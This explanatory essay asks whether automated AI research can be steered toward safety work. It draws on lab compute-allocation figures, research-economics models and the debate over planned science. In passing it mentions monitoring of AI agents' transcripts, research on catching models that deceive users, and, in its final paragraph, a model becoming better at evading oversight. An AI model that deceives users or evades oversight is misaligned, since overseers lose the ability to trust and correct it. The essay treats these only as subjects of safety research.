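# Can automated AI research be steered toward safety problems?

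## What it means to steer automated AI research

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems propose, run or interpret the work, with people supervising to varying degrees. It has grown quickly. At Anthropic, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Steering this research means influencing which problems it addresses. For example, a lab can assign a thousand agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to make training runs cheaper or to look for ways to catch a model that deceives its users. Governments and foundations have long tried to influence which problems human scientists work on through grants, equipment and calls for proposals, and economists have studied how well those efforts worked. It is far from obvious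 that the same tools would move automated AI research toward safety problems.

### Direction and speed

The direction of research is the set of problems being worked on, and its speed is how fast that work advances. Most of the public evidence about automated AI research concerns speed. The fullest study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, drew on internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to a summary by the nonprofit Globaia, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is probably twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the evaluators. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders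 have little to check these estimates against.

Even a perfect estimate of the speedup would not show what the lab used it for. A lab that works twice as fast may have used the extra work to make models more powerful, safer, or both. Proposals for "pacing" AI are also mainly about speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean moderating the date at which developers reach a specified level of capability.

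### Capability research, safety research and compute

Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, by training stronger models and testing better training methods. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and evaluation (testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Both kinds of research need compute (chips and time to run them), as do the services a lab sells.

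The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the competition for chips as an equation. If *x* is the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share that serves customers, then

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

An extra point for safety has to come out of one of the other two shares. If it comes from the customers' share, the direction of research changes but every new capability still arrives when it would have. If it comes from capability research, capabilities also arrive later. Gan describes the choice as a quantitative form of differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

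The equation assumes that someone can tell *x* from *s*, which is often hard. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a safety question because people may have to oversee systems more able than they are. But the agents were scored on the share of the stronger model's potential performance that the weak supervision recovered, and a lab that cared only about a better product would also want a high score. A capability advance that comes from safety research is called capability spillover.

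Anyone who wants to measure or limit capability research has to decide how to classify work that also helps safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, including work that does both. Their central examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. They call the remaining research, which has minimal effect on capabilities, "non-capabilities R&D".

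Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar view in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and under which restricting capability work slows AI progress even when companies reframe their projects to escape it. They point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly because it leaves companies free to spend the remaining compute on safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

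That rule is sensible if the aim is to slow capability research. It is less suited to increasing the amount of safety research, because a lab gets no credit for moving people and chips into work that benefits both safety and capabilities. The lab's published safety share is therefore a minimum.

### How an automated project runs

An automated research project has the same steps as a human one: choosing a problem, choosing a method, running the experiment and judging the result. AI systems have taken over some of these steps much faster than others.

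Automation has advanced furthest in choosing methods and running experiments. Anthropic reports that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that in research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. The company runs the same test on each new model, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test covers only the middle of a project.

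Evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, the results are stronger evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers.

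As of mid-2026, it was still mostly people who decided which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. In the weak-supervisor experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment.

A person can set a project's direction at the start, which is the obvious place, or at the end, through the rubric that scores the results, which matters about as much. An agent that tries hundreds of variants will pursue whatever raises its score, so whoever wrote the rubric has steered the work without looking at a single run. During the project, the budget determines how many experiments run, on how large a model and for how long. Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress is mostly a function of such resources. Funders and managers have the least control over method, because the agents now work it out for themselves.

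Automation also makes each choice of problem matter more. If setting direction shrinks to a single-digit percentage of the work and people spend most of their time on it, each researcher steers far more work than before. One person's choice of problem can then determine whether the output of many agents is useful or wasted.

### Three levers

Funding is the most familiar way to steer research. It pays for researchers and their compute, and it can come from outside grants or a lab's own budget. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a proposal that Gan cites as a forerunner of the current ones. A government could also attach conditions to the money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, suggests identifying the automated research activities likely to pose severe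 risks and, once they cross a threshold, offering incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as to research that makes further automation safer or to spreading existing AI more widely.

Labs can steer research by deciding how their compute is used. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Such a limit would target automated research specifically, since a lab could restrict the agents' compute without changing how much its human researchers get.

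Agenda-setting means naming a problem and inviting others to work on it through calls for proposals, prizes, benchmarks and published research agendas. Anthropic's institute, for instance, has published an agenda with four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems in use, and AI-driven research and development. Such an agenda costs little to publish and doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. A benchmark may influence automated researchers more, because they need a score to work against. Calls for proposals usually come with money, so in practice agenda-setting overlaps with funding.

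### What Anthropic measured

Until September 2026, there was little public information on how much of the research inside a lab was led by AI systems, or what share of the lab's chips went to safety. On September 17, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for both, and for how well people oversee the company's agents.

The automation figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, through AI that assists, collaborates, and then leads, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less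 than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, but none was fully autonomous.

To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Because Claude helped do the work, described it and graded it, there is good reason to want an outside check. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for moderate grading errors to erase, unless the grader's standards also changed.

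Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as AI coming to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research takes. The 26% figure does not establish that this has happened, because an agent can lead work it did not choose. For example, it can lead the repair of a training run without any say in why the run exists.

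People appear to see little of the agents' work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of these go to human reviewers. The system looks for dangerous actions and doesn't check whether the agents are working on the right problems. With so little human review, anyone who wants to influence the direction of the research will have to do it mainly through goals, rubrics and budgets.

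Anthropic measured its compute use over a single week, July 13 to 20. About 6% of its research and development compute went to safety research. Within AI-driven research and development, the safety share was about 12%. (This follows IT之家's fuller account; EconoTimes instead takes the 12% to be the portion of research compute that AI-driven work used.) If IT之家's account is right, the share of compute going to safety was about twice as large in the automated part of Anthropic's research as in its research overall. Anthropic may have decided to point agents at safety problems, or the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute, may mostly fall outside the AI-driven category.

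Anthropic regards both shares as conservative because they leave out work that advances capability and safety together, as well as a separate block of compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen how people use its models. The company adds that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of total effort. That caveat is fair. A 6% share may support a larger safety programme than one would expect, but a lab could also raise the share without getting much more safety research if the programme lacks ideas or people.

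A promise of "20% for safety" would also mean quite different amounts depending on whether it referred to all compute or only research compute. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example allocation, 64% of all compute goes to capability research and 4% to non-capability research, so non-capability research gets about 6% of research compute. Gan's baseline gives 50% of all compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, so safety gets about 9% of research compute. Neither of these two splits is a measurement of a real lab.

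Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures by giving them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that every frontier company publish regular, audited accounts of how it uses its compute.

### Who decides today

For now, a lab's management makes the decision. In the filing for its share offering, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". The company decides how to divide it among customers, internal use, research and building new models. Chips that serve customers today can run a safety experiment tomorrow, so management could redirect a good deal of research quickly without buying anything.

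A lab would still have to take the chips for safety research from other uses. Anthropic states in the same filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so a safety team's request competes with the needs of paying customers and the next model. The supply of compute is also less flexible over longer periods, and the company warns investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Outside funders can pay for research elsewhere, and governments can offer incentives or pass laws, but neither takes part in a lab's decisions about how to divide its chips.

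There are three main positions on what would move automated AI research toward safety. The most optimistic is that people and agents will take up safety problems once enough money and compute are available. The second is that research resists central steering, because those closest to the work know best which problems are ready to be worked on, and will often relabel what they were already doing to satisfy a funder. The third is that neither money nor agendas will shift the balance while labs are free to expand capability research, so that research has to be limited first.

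## The view that research follows money and compute

The present mix of AI research arose without a plan, largely because labs chose work they expected to be profitable. The case for steering starts from this history. If profit explains why so little compute goes to safety, then a funder or manager who changes what is profitable should be able to change what researchers study. Economists have examined this argument for basic science, medicine and clean energy, but only some of their findings apply to AI.

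### Why firms do too little safety research

The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow gave the classic explanation around 1960. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Copying information costs almost nothing, so the first buyer can become a rival seller. Buyers also can't tell what a finding is worth until they see it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Patents only partly help, because using a finding tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to their next job. Research is also risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed.

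Arrow concluded that private firms will underinvest in research, especially basic research, whose results are used only in further research. He thought governments, or other bodies "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to pay for the research that firms did not fund.

That argument explains a shortage of research in general. The mix is also wrong if the shortage is worse for safety, and there are good reasons to think it is. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train models can keep the method to itself for a while and sell a better product. If it finds a reliable way to catch deceptive models, it also gains something, but most of the benefit of an avoided disaster goes to people who never pay the lab. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), the gap is probably serious for exploratory work, such as finding fundamentally different ways to build powerful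 AI, because the costs come upfront and much of the benefit goes to others.

Some investment in safety is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety as a result. Competition among the firms generally raises this investment. But the incentive covers only harms that the customers suffer. A company that runs a chatbot loses money when the chatbot insults a client, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance that some future model escapes human control.

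Most economists accept that governments should support research, but a common view is that the market should then choose the topics. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, thinks competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, and he points to many failed attempts by governments to pick winning technologies. But he argues that the market favors technologies whose harms fall on outsiders and those that sell far above cost. A government can correct for both without guessing which project will succeed. He offers two estimates, which he calls suggestive. In US health care, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology would be a little under half of what the market produces. In the car industry, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology would be around half the market's, even counting only climate damage within the United States.

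Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI. Acemoglu could start from a published estimate of the social cost of carbon, $185 a ton worldwide, but there is no agreed figure for the harm that a unit of capability research does to outsiders. Gan, for example, runs his calculations once with a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and once with 25%, and subsidies based on those two numbers would differ enormously.

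Still, research responds when the payoffs change. The economist Amy Finkelstein, whose work Acemoglu reviews, studied policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines or protected their makers from lawsuits. Clinical trials of those vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely. She found no matching rise in patents, perhaps because the necessary knowledge already existed, so the policies may have brought old ideas to market without producing many new ones. Demand for Covid-19 vaccines did produce new science, and carmakers shifted their patenting toward cleaner engines when fuel prices rose.

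Nelson later saw a weakness in the reasoning that he and Arrow had made popular. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalls arguing that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories, which are more used to publishing what they find. But he objects to explaining those institutions simply as a response to market failure, since showing that one arrangement works badly does not explain how another works. Similarly, AI labs may well do too little safety research, but that does not show that a ministry or a foundation would know which projects to fund.

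### How a subsidy can tip the balance

A model from climate economics offers the most hopeful version of the argument, because a funder in it can push research in a new direction and then stop paying. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind power and coal power. In each period, every scientist works in whichever sector they expect to earn more in. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine in that sector by a fixed proportion and collects the profits on it for one period.

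The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

*R* = *h* × *p*^(1/(1 − *α*)) × *L* × *A*.

Each of the four letters *h*, *p*, *L* and *A* is also a ratio of clean to dirty:

- *h* compares the chances that a research project succeeds.
- *p* compares the prices of the two inputs. A better machine is worth more where its output sells for more, which draws research toward the backward sector, whose output is scarce. The exponent depends on *α*, the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third.
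- *L* compares the numbers of workers. A bigger sector buys more machines.
- *A* compares the levels of technology that past research has left behind. A success in an advanced sector improves on something already good, so it earns more.

Prices and employment themselves depend on technology, and once they are worked out the formula becomes

*R* = *h* × *g*^(*k* − 1) × *A*^*k*, with *k* = (1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1).

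Here *g* compares how much the two technologies improve during the current period, which depends on where the scientists go. The sign of *k* depends on *ε*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when their relative price changes. If *ε* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, *k* is positive, and a lead in technology attracts more research, whereas if *ε* is below 1, they are complements, *k* is negative, and research goes to whichever sector is behind.

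Suppose *ε* is 4, so *k* is 2, and projects in the two sectors are equally likely to succeed. Suppose also that a sector improves by 10% in any period when all the scientists work in it, and that clean technology starts at 80% of the level of dirty technology. If everyone works on dirty technology, *R* is 0.8² ÷ 1.1, or 0.58. A scientist who switched to clean research would earn 58 cents for every dollar the others earned, so nobody switches. A subsidy that raises clean profits by 72% makes up the difference, and everyone moves to clean research. The table shows what happens to the economy from then on. Its profit column shows what a scientist could expect from clean research without a subsidy if all the others went back to dirty research.

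| Periods of subsidy so far | Clean technology relative to dirty | Profit from clean research relative to dirty | Subsidy still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.58 | about 72% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | about 42% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | about 17% |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.03 | none |

After three periods the government can stop paying, because clean research is then the better choice for each scientist whatever the others do, and every further success widens its lead. The same mechanism makes delay expensive. If the government waits one period while dirty technology improves by another 10%, it needs a starting subsidy of about 108% and has to keep paying for four periods.

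Acemoglu and colleagues also compare paying for clean research with taxing dirty production, and find that the best policy in their model uses both. In one of their calibrated cases, a government that relied on the carbon tax alone would have to start it 40 times higher. This gives some support to funding safety research, since directly supporting the research one wants may allow much lighter restrictions on the rest.

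The model also assumes that scientists lose nothing by changing fields. Human scientists lose time, skill and output when they move, a loss known as a switching cost. Adding even a small switching cost to the model makes environmental disaster more likely, although a higher carbon tax can still prevent it. AI agents come closer to the original assumption, because a lab can reassign a thousand of them overnight and they have no half-finished books or grant renewals to keep them in their old field. How much that helps depends on whether the agents are as good at the new problem as at the old one.

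### Is safety a substitute for capability?

Whether the subsidy can ever stop depends on *ε*. With *α* at one third, the model gives three different answers:

- If *ε* is 1.5 or more, a temporary subsidy is enough, provided that the environment is in good enough shape to begin with.
- If *ε* is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still moves the scientists, but dirty production keeps growing anyway, so only permanent intervention prevents a disaster.
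- If *ε* is below 1, a temporary subsidy has no effect on how scientists divide themselves in the long run, and the only way to avoid disaster is to stop growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues think energy belongs in the top group, because a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm can replace one from a coal plant.

Most safety research looks like a complement to capability, not a substitute for it. No customer buys interpretability instead of a coding agent. A powerful model is worth more if people can trust it, and a technique for supervising models is worthless without a model to supervise. In this respect, safety research is more like the filter on a coal plant's chimney than like a wind farm. Safety and capability teams do compete for the same chips, but that concerns how a lab divides its budget, whereas *ε* describes what buyers do with the product.

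*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. This is evidence of how researchers think of their own work, and they have some reason to prefer this answer. An online post, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, compares alignment to clean energy in its title. A reader's reply points out that techniques invented for alignment can be used for capabilities, and vice versa. This weakens the comparison, because wind turbines don't make coal plants more efficient.

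If safety and capability were complements in the model's sense, the market should already be correcting the balance between them. Research would move to whichever field was behind until it caught up, and scientists would then split evenly between the two if their chances of success were equal. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic measured for safety is far from an even split. The most likely explanation is that customers treat safety as a complement only where they can notice its absence. They pay for models that follow instructions and don't leak data, and labs supply them. No customer pays for protection against rarer and larger harms, so none would take over when a funder leaves, and support would have to last as long as capabilities keep growing.

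The energy analogy fits well in one place, the choice between different ways of building a capable AI system. Someone who needs a coding agent cares little about its internal design. If researchers developed a design whose behaviour people could verify, and it worked as well as the usual kind, it could take over the market without further support. This is the strongest case for a large, temporary programme, but the safer design would start out behind. In the example above, a safer design that started at a fifth of the level of ordinary AI would need a subsidy of about 2,650% at the outset and 18 periods of support.

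Research may also not stay where a subsidy puts it. In the 2012 model, progress in one sector makes later work easier in that sector only. Acemoglu later estimated the strength of this effect on a scale from 0 to 1, and got between 0.14 and 0.24 for car engines and automation, and 0.07 or less for medical research. For a field to tip completely, this number multiplied by a measure of substitutability has to exceed 1, and the product is well below 1 in all his main estimates. With figures like these, some of the gain from a temporary push would remain for a while, but research would drift back toward its old balance once the money stopped. A funder who plans to leave after a few years should probably not count on a permanent shift, even in a field where the technologies are close substitutes.

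### Getting protection first

Differential technological development, Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, aims to change the order in which technologies arrive. It does not depend on pushing a market from one technology to another. Even if a dangerous technology is bound to come eventually, a defence that exists a year before it is worth far more than one that comes a year after.

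Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have applied this to AI. They favour speeding up protective applications partly because a single lab or funder can do it alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may take agreement among many. They suggest collecting training data for automated alignment research in advance, building the surrounding tools, and persuading the people who control compute to assign large amounts of it to safety as soon as the systems can do the work. Even a small speedup could matter if it makes a protective application arrive before a dangerous capability instead of after it.

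With automation, the amount of safety research depends on how much a lab spends on it and how well AI can do it. If capability research becomes easier to automate than safety research, the same division of the budget will produce less safety progress relative to capability progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks this could well happen for a time, because capability research has better metrics for agents to optimize and safety research may require more philosophical judgement.

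He expects the imbalance to be temporary. Once AI systems are far more able than people, they could probably automate almost any field well, and the distribution of progress would then depend on who gives compute to which fields and how quickly returns diminish in each. This is the clearest statement of the view that research follows resources, and if it is right, choosing a direction for research means deciding how to allocate compute. But the claim concerns systems well beyond today's. In the middle period, when AI has automated some fields and not others, extra compute advances safety research only to the extent that the agents can do that research.

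Cotton-Barratt thinks the middle period is also the most dangerous. *Safety tax functions* describes how much developers have to invest in safety to keep risk at a given level as capabilities grow, and treats a rise to a peak as typical. For AI, he expects this "tax" to be low at first, because systems about as able as people have few ways to threaten humanity as a whole. He expects it to peak for mildly or moderately superhuman systems, and to fall again once researchers know how to build minds that reason safely by design. He is not very confident in this, but if it is roughly right, support for safety research need not last forever, even though safety and capability are complements. Support would have to be largest at the peak, and funders and labs would need to arrange it beforehand.

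### The demand for a third

The best-known proposal for how much to spend, published in *Science* in 2024, is that at least a third of research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Its co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both founders of modern deep learning.

Current shares look far smaller. Anthropic's 6% would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third, and even the 12% it measured within AI-driven research would have to nearly triple. But the comparison is loose. A budget includes salaries, so safety's share of the money may well exceed its share of the compute. "Ethical use" also covers work that Anthropic may not count as safety research, and the company's figures are conservative. These differences probably narrow the gap but seem unlikely to close it.

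How much safety's share must grow to reach a third of research compute also depends on where the extra chips come from. In Gan's baseline, capability research gets 50% of all compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. If the extra chips come from capability research, safety has to rise to about 18% of all compute. If they come from customers, total research compute grows, so safety has to rise to 25%, and the customers' share falls to 25%.

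The economics above doesn't yield a third, or any other particular number. Arrow saw the same problem with public spending on research in general. In principle, a funder should keep spending until another dollar would do more good elsewhere, but nobody can calculate that point in advance. He thought funders could at best estimate the returns on past research, and spend more if they had been high and less if they had been low. Doing that for safety research would require measuring how much risk past work has removed.

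## The view that research direction resists central steering

A funder who wants more safety research has to decide which problems to pay for. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that no central authority can make such choices well, and that trying to would bring science "virtually to a standstill". He was responding to a British movement that wanted scientists to work to a plan. Economists have raised their own objections, mostly in disputes over industrial policy.

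### The case for planned science

The physicist J. D. Bernal (1938) argued for planning in *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded his 1939 book of the same title. He claimed that hunger, war and much disease continued only because of outdated political and economic systems, and that a well-funded scientific drive could find the causes of many other evils. According to *Science or Society?* (Tyabji, 1999), Bernal opens the book by observing that the First World War and the economic crisis had shown how easily people can use science destructively and wastefully.

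Bernal's best point is that if scientists ignore the social effects of their work, others will direct it for them, and science becomes "a helpless tool in the hands of forces" that scientists did not choose. He blamed capitalism, and expected a socialist world organisation to replace it. But he did not want to put scientists under orders. Within science, he wrote, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He also expected science to keep producing radical changes that nobody could predict. He and Polanyi therefore had similar views of how scientists work together, but disagreed about whether society should choose the goals of research.

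### Polanyi's puzzle

Polanyi asks what would happen if people doing the same work could no longer see one another. Women shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists would soon run out of good problems, because each new problem grows out of other people's results. He concludes that scientists are coordinating their work even though nobody is in charge.

To explain how, he imagines a huge jigsaw puzzle that many helpers have to finish quickly. If they divide the pieces among themselves, few of any one helper's pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a complete duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member. The helpers work together effectively if they all work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directs all the helpers from the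 centre, the team can do only as much as that person could do alone.

Polanyi calls the way scientists successfully coordinate their work mutual adjustment. They read one another's published results, and each picks a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for their own abilities. Progress is fastest when each step falls to "the person most competent to do so", and a planner doesn't know who that is. Each scientist understands only a tiny fraction of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements give all of science a common standard.

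Polanyi accepted moving money between fields. He wanted grants to go to "the growing points of science", as scientists themselves judged them, and he didn't mind whether the money was public or private. But he rejected steering science toward a purpose from outside: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

Polanyi's main historical evidence is an episode from 1945, when the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. He helped write the chemistry list and found it too vague and trivial to support. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research, which had almost no effect. One concerned chemistry, and nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry there. He took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on the choices scientists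 make for themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because he mentions no funding attached to the recommendations, so the episode mainly shows that a list has little influence by itself.

### Knowledge that stays local

The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a similar argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that the dispute over planning is about whether one authority should do it or many separate people, and that the better system is the one that uses more of what people already know. Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Statistics can't convey it to a planner, because compiling them means lumping unlike things together. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the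 economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why.

Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, where he allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might do best, although someone would still have to choose them. This seems to favour letting experts set the agenda for AI safety research. But research also depends on local knowledge, such as which experiment failed for an uninteresting reason and which odd result deserves another week of work.

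Automation makes some of this knowledge easier to collect, because agents leave written records. Anthropic has already had Claude sort its work records by task, and a manager who distrusts the categories can check them against the records. But a manager can't learn from records what nobody has found out yet, such as whether a method for catching deceptive models will still work on stronger ones.

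In Hayek's economy, prices coordinate people's decisions without a central planner. They would not help much to steer research toward safety either, because no customer pays for protection against the rarest and largest harms.

### Discoveries from unexpected places

In January 1945, someone on a BBC discussion programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, but the atomic bomb became one within months. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905, because scientists first had to make a dozen or more other major discoveries. A planner looking for useful work that year would therefore have passed over relativity.

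By the same reasoning, the method that makes powerful AI trustworthy may come from research that no safety funder would recognise as relevant today. This supports spending part of a safety budget on work with no obvious application, but it is a poor reason to leave the present balance alone, because accidental discoveries can be dangerous as well as protective, as Polanyi's own example shows. They also come in no particular order, and relativity had no big technical use until forty years after it was published. A defence against dangerous AI is most useful if it arrives before the danger does.

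### Problems that money cannot yet solve

In 1977 Richard Nelson asked why the United States could land a man on the moon but could not fix its urban ghettos. In 2011 he wrote that the problem was less politics than the fact that, "given existing knowledge, there were no clear paths to a solution". Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice*, cite this passage to argue against large government programmes. They argue that the moon landing and the atomic bomb were well-defined technical projects, while President Nixon's war on cancer set goals that the science of the 1970s could not reach.

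Some AI safety problems may be like cancer in 1971, in that extra funding may not bring quick progress. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. They judged whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on expected progress. Some involved security engineering, such as protecting hardware and software supply chains. Others concerned a deep understanding of models, including how to extract information a model has learned.

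O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes that run for several years. That is plausible for security engineering, where people broadly know what to build. For research on understanding models, a bigger budget might only pay for more attempts with no clear path. The survey can't separate the two cases because respondents were asked about a single sum of money.

Still, 52 of the 53 specialists named at least one area they considered important and ready for funding. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. These results are rough, since only three to nine people rated each of the top five areas and specialists may be too hopeful about their own fields, but they suggest that a funder could usefully spend money now. However, nearly all of that money might go to problems with quick, measurable results, which would raise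 the safety share without progress on the hardest problems.

### Who captures a mission

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the leading modern defender of steering. In *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018), she argues that governments should set concrete goals for society and draw many industries into meeting them. One of her examples is a European Union target to halve plastic litter at sea by 2030.

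Her critics reply that interest groups will capture such missions, because governments have to design a mission with the companies it affects, and established companies have the most influence. EPICENTER's *Time to question the entrepreneurial state and the mission economy* (2023) calls capture "bound to take place". Henrekson and colleagues cite Brazil's attempt to build a shipbuilding industry, in which trade unions helped win extensive support for uncompetitive domestic suppliers. They add that officials have interests too, and that agencies describe their own missions too favourably. They also report on a review of 49 missions, a third of which researchers had judged successful without looking at actual costs or comparing the mission with other uses of the money.

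The review shows that the evidence for missions is poor, but a mission that nobody costed properly may still have been worthwhile. The critics also rely heavily on case studies of failures, which can't show that capture is inevitable. Free-market economists aren't the only ones who worry about capture, though. Tax Research UK (2026), which criticises Mazzucato from the left, warns that corporations could capture or dilute missions in an economy driven by profit.

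Mazzucato replies that choosing a direction is different from picking a winning firm, because the government sets the goal and works with whoever is willing to pursue it. She argues that a precise goal makes capture harder, since outsiders can check progress. She also says a mission should consist of many projects, some of which will fail, and leave room for bottom-up experiments and lucky discoveries. In *Directing Growth*, Mazzucato (2025) adds that governments should attach conditions to their money, as Germany's state development bank did when it tied loans for steelmakers to cutting carbon. She also wants governments to employ their own experts instead of relying on consultants.

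These safeguards are a better response to the critics than her rejection of public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials as self-interested. Lobbying can succeed when officials are only a little self-interested, or when they just know less than the lobbyists.

Governments often know less about AI than AI labs do. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they worried about industry capture because the US government depends on the AI industry for expertise. The labs would also be the organisations most willing and able to join a safety mission, and they would have good reason to favour safety work that also improves their products.

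Planners can also follow fashion. O'Brien and colleagues warn that funders without clear priorities may back the most visible labs and the prevailing approaches over better but less publicised work. Independent scientists follow fashions too, and the Royal Society's list of neglected subjects was partly an attempt to correct for this. But when a single planner follows a fashion, nobody outside the plan has the money to try something else.

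### Betting on the wrong agenda

Researchers disagree about what the goal of AI safety is, so a precise goal is hard to write. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings of alignment in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: that an AI system reliably does what its developers want, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not pursue aims that could end with AI taking control from people.

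Work toward one of these aims can hurt another. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up, for example, helps with the first two, but someone worried about a takeover may object because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could be better at evading oversight. A lab with a narrow mission would have to choose between these aims, while a lab with a broad one could count almost any product improvement as safety work.

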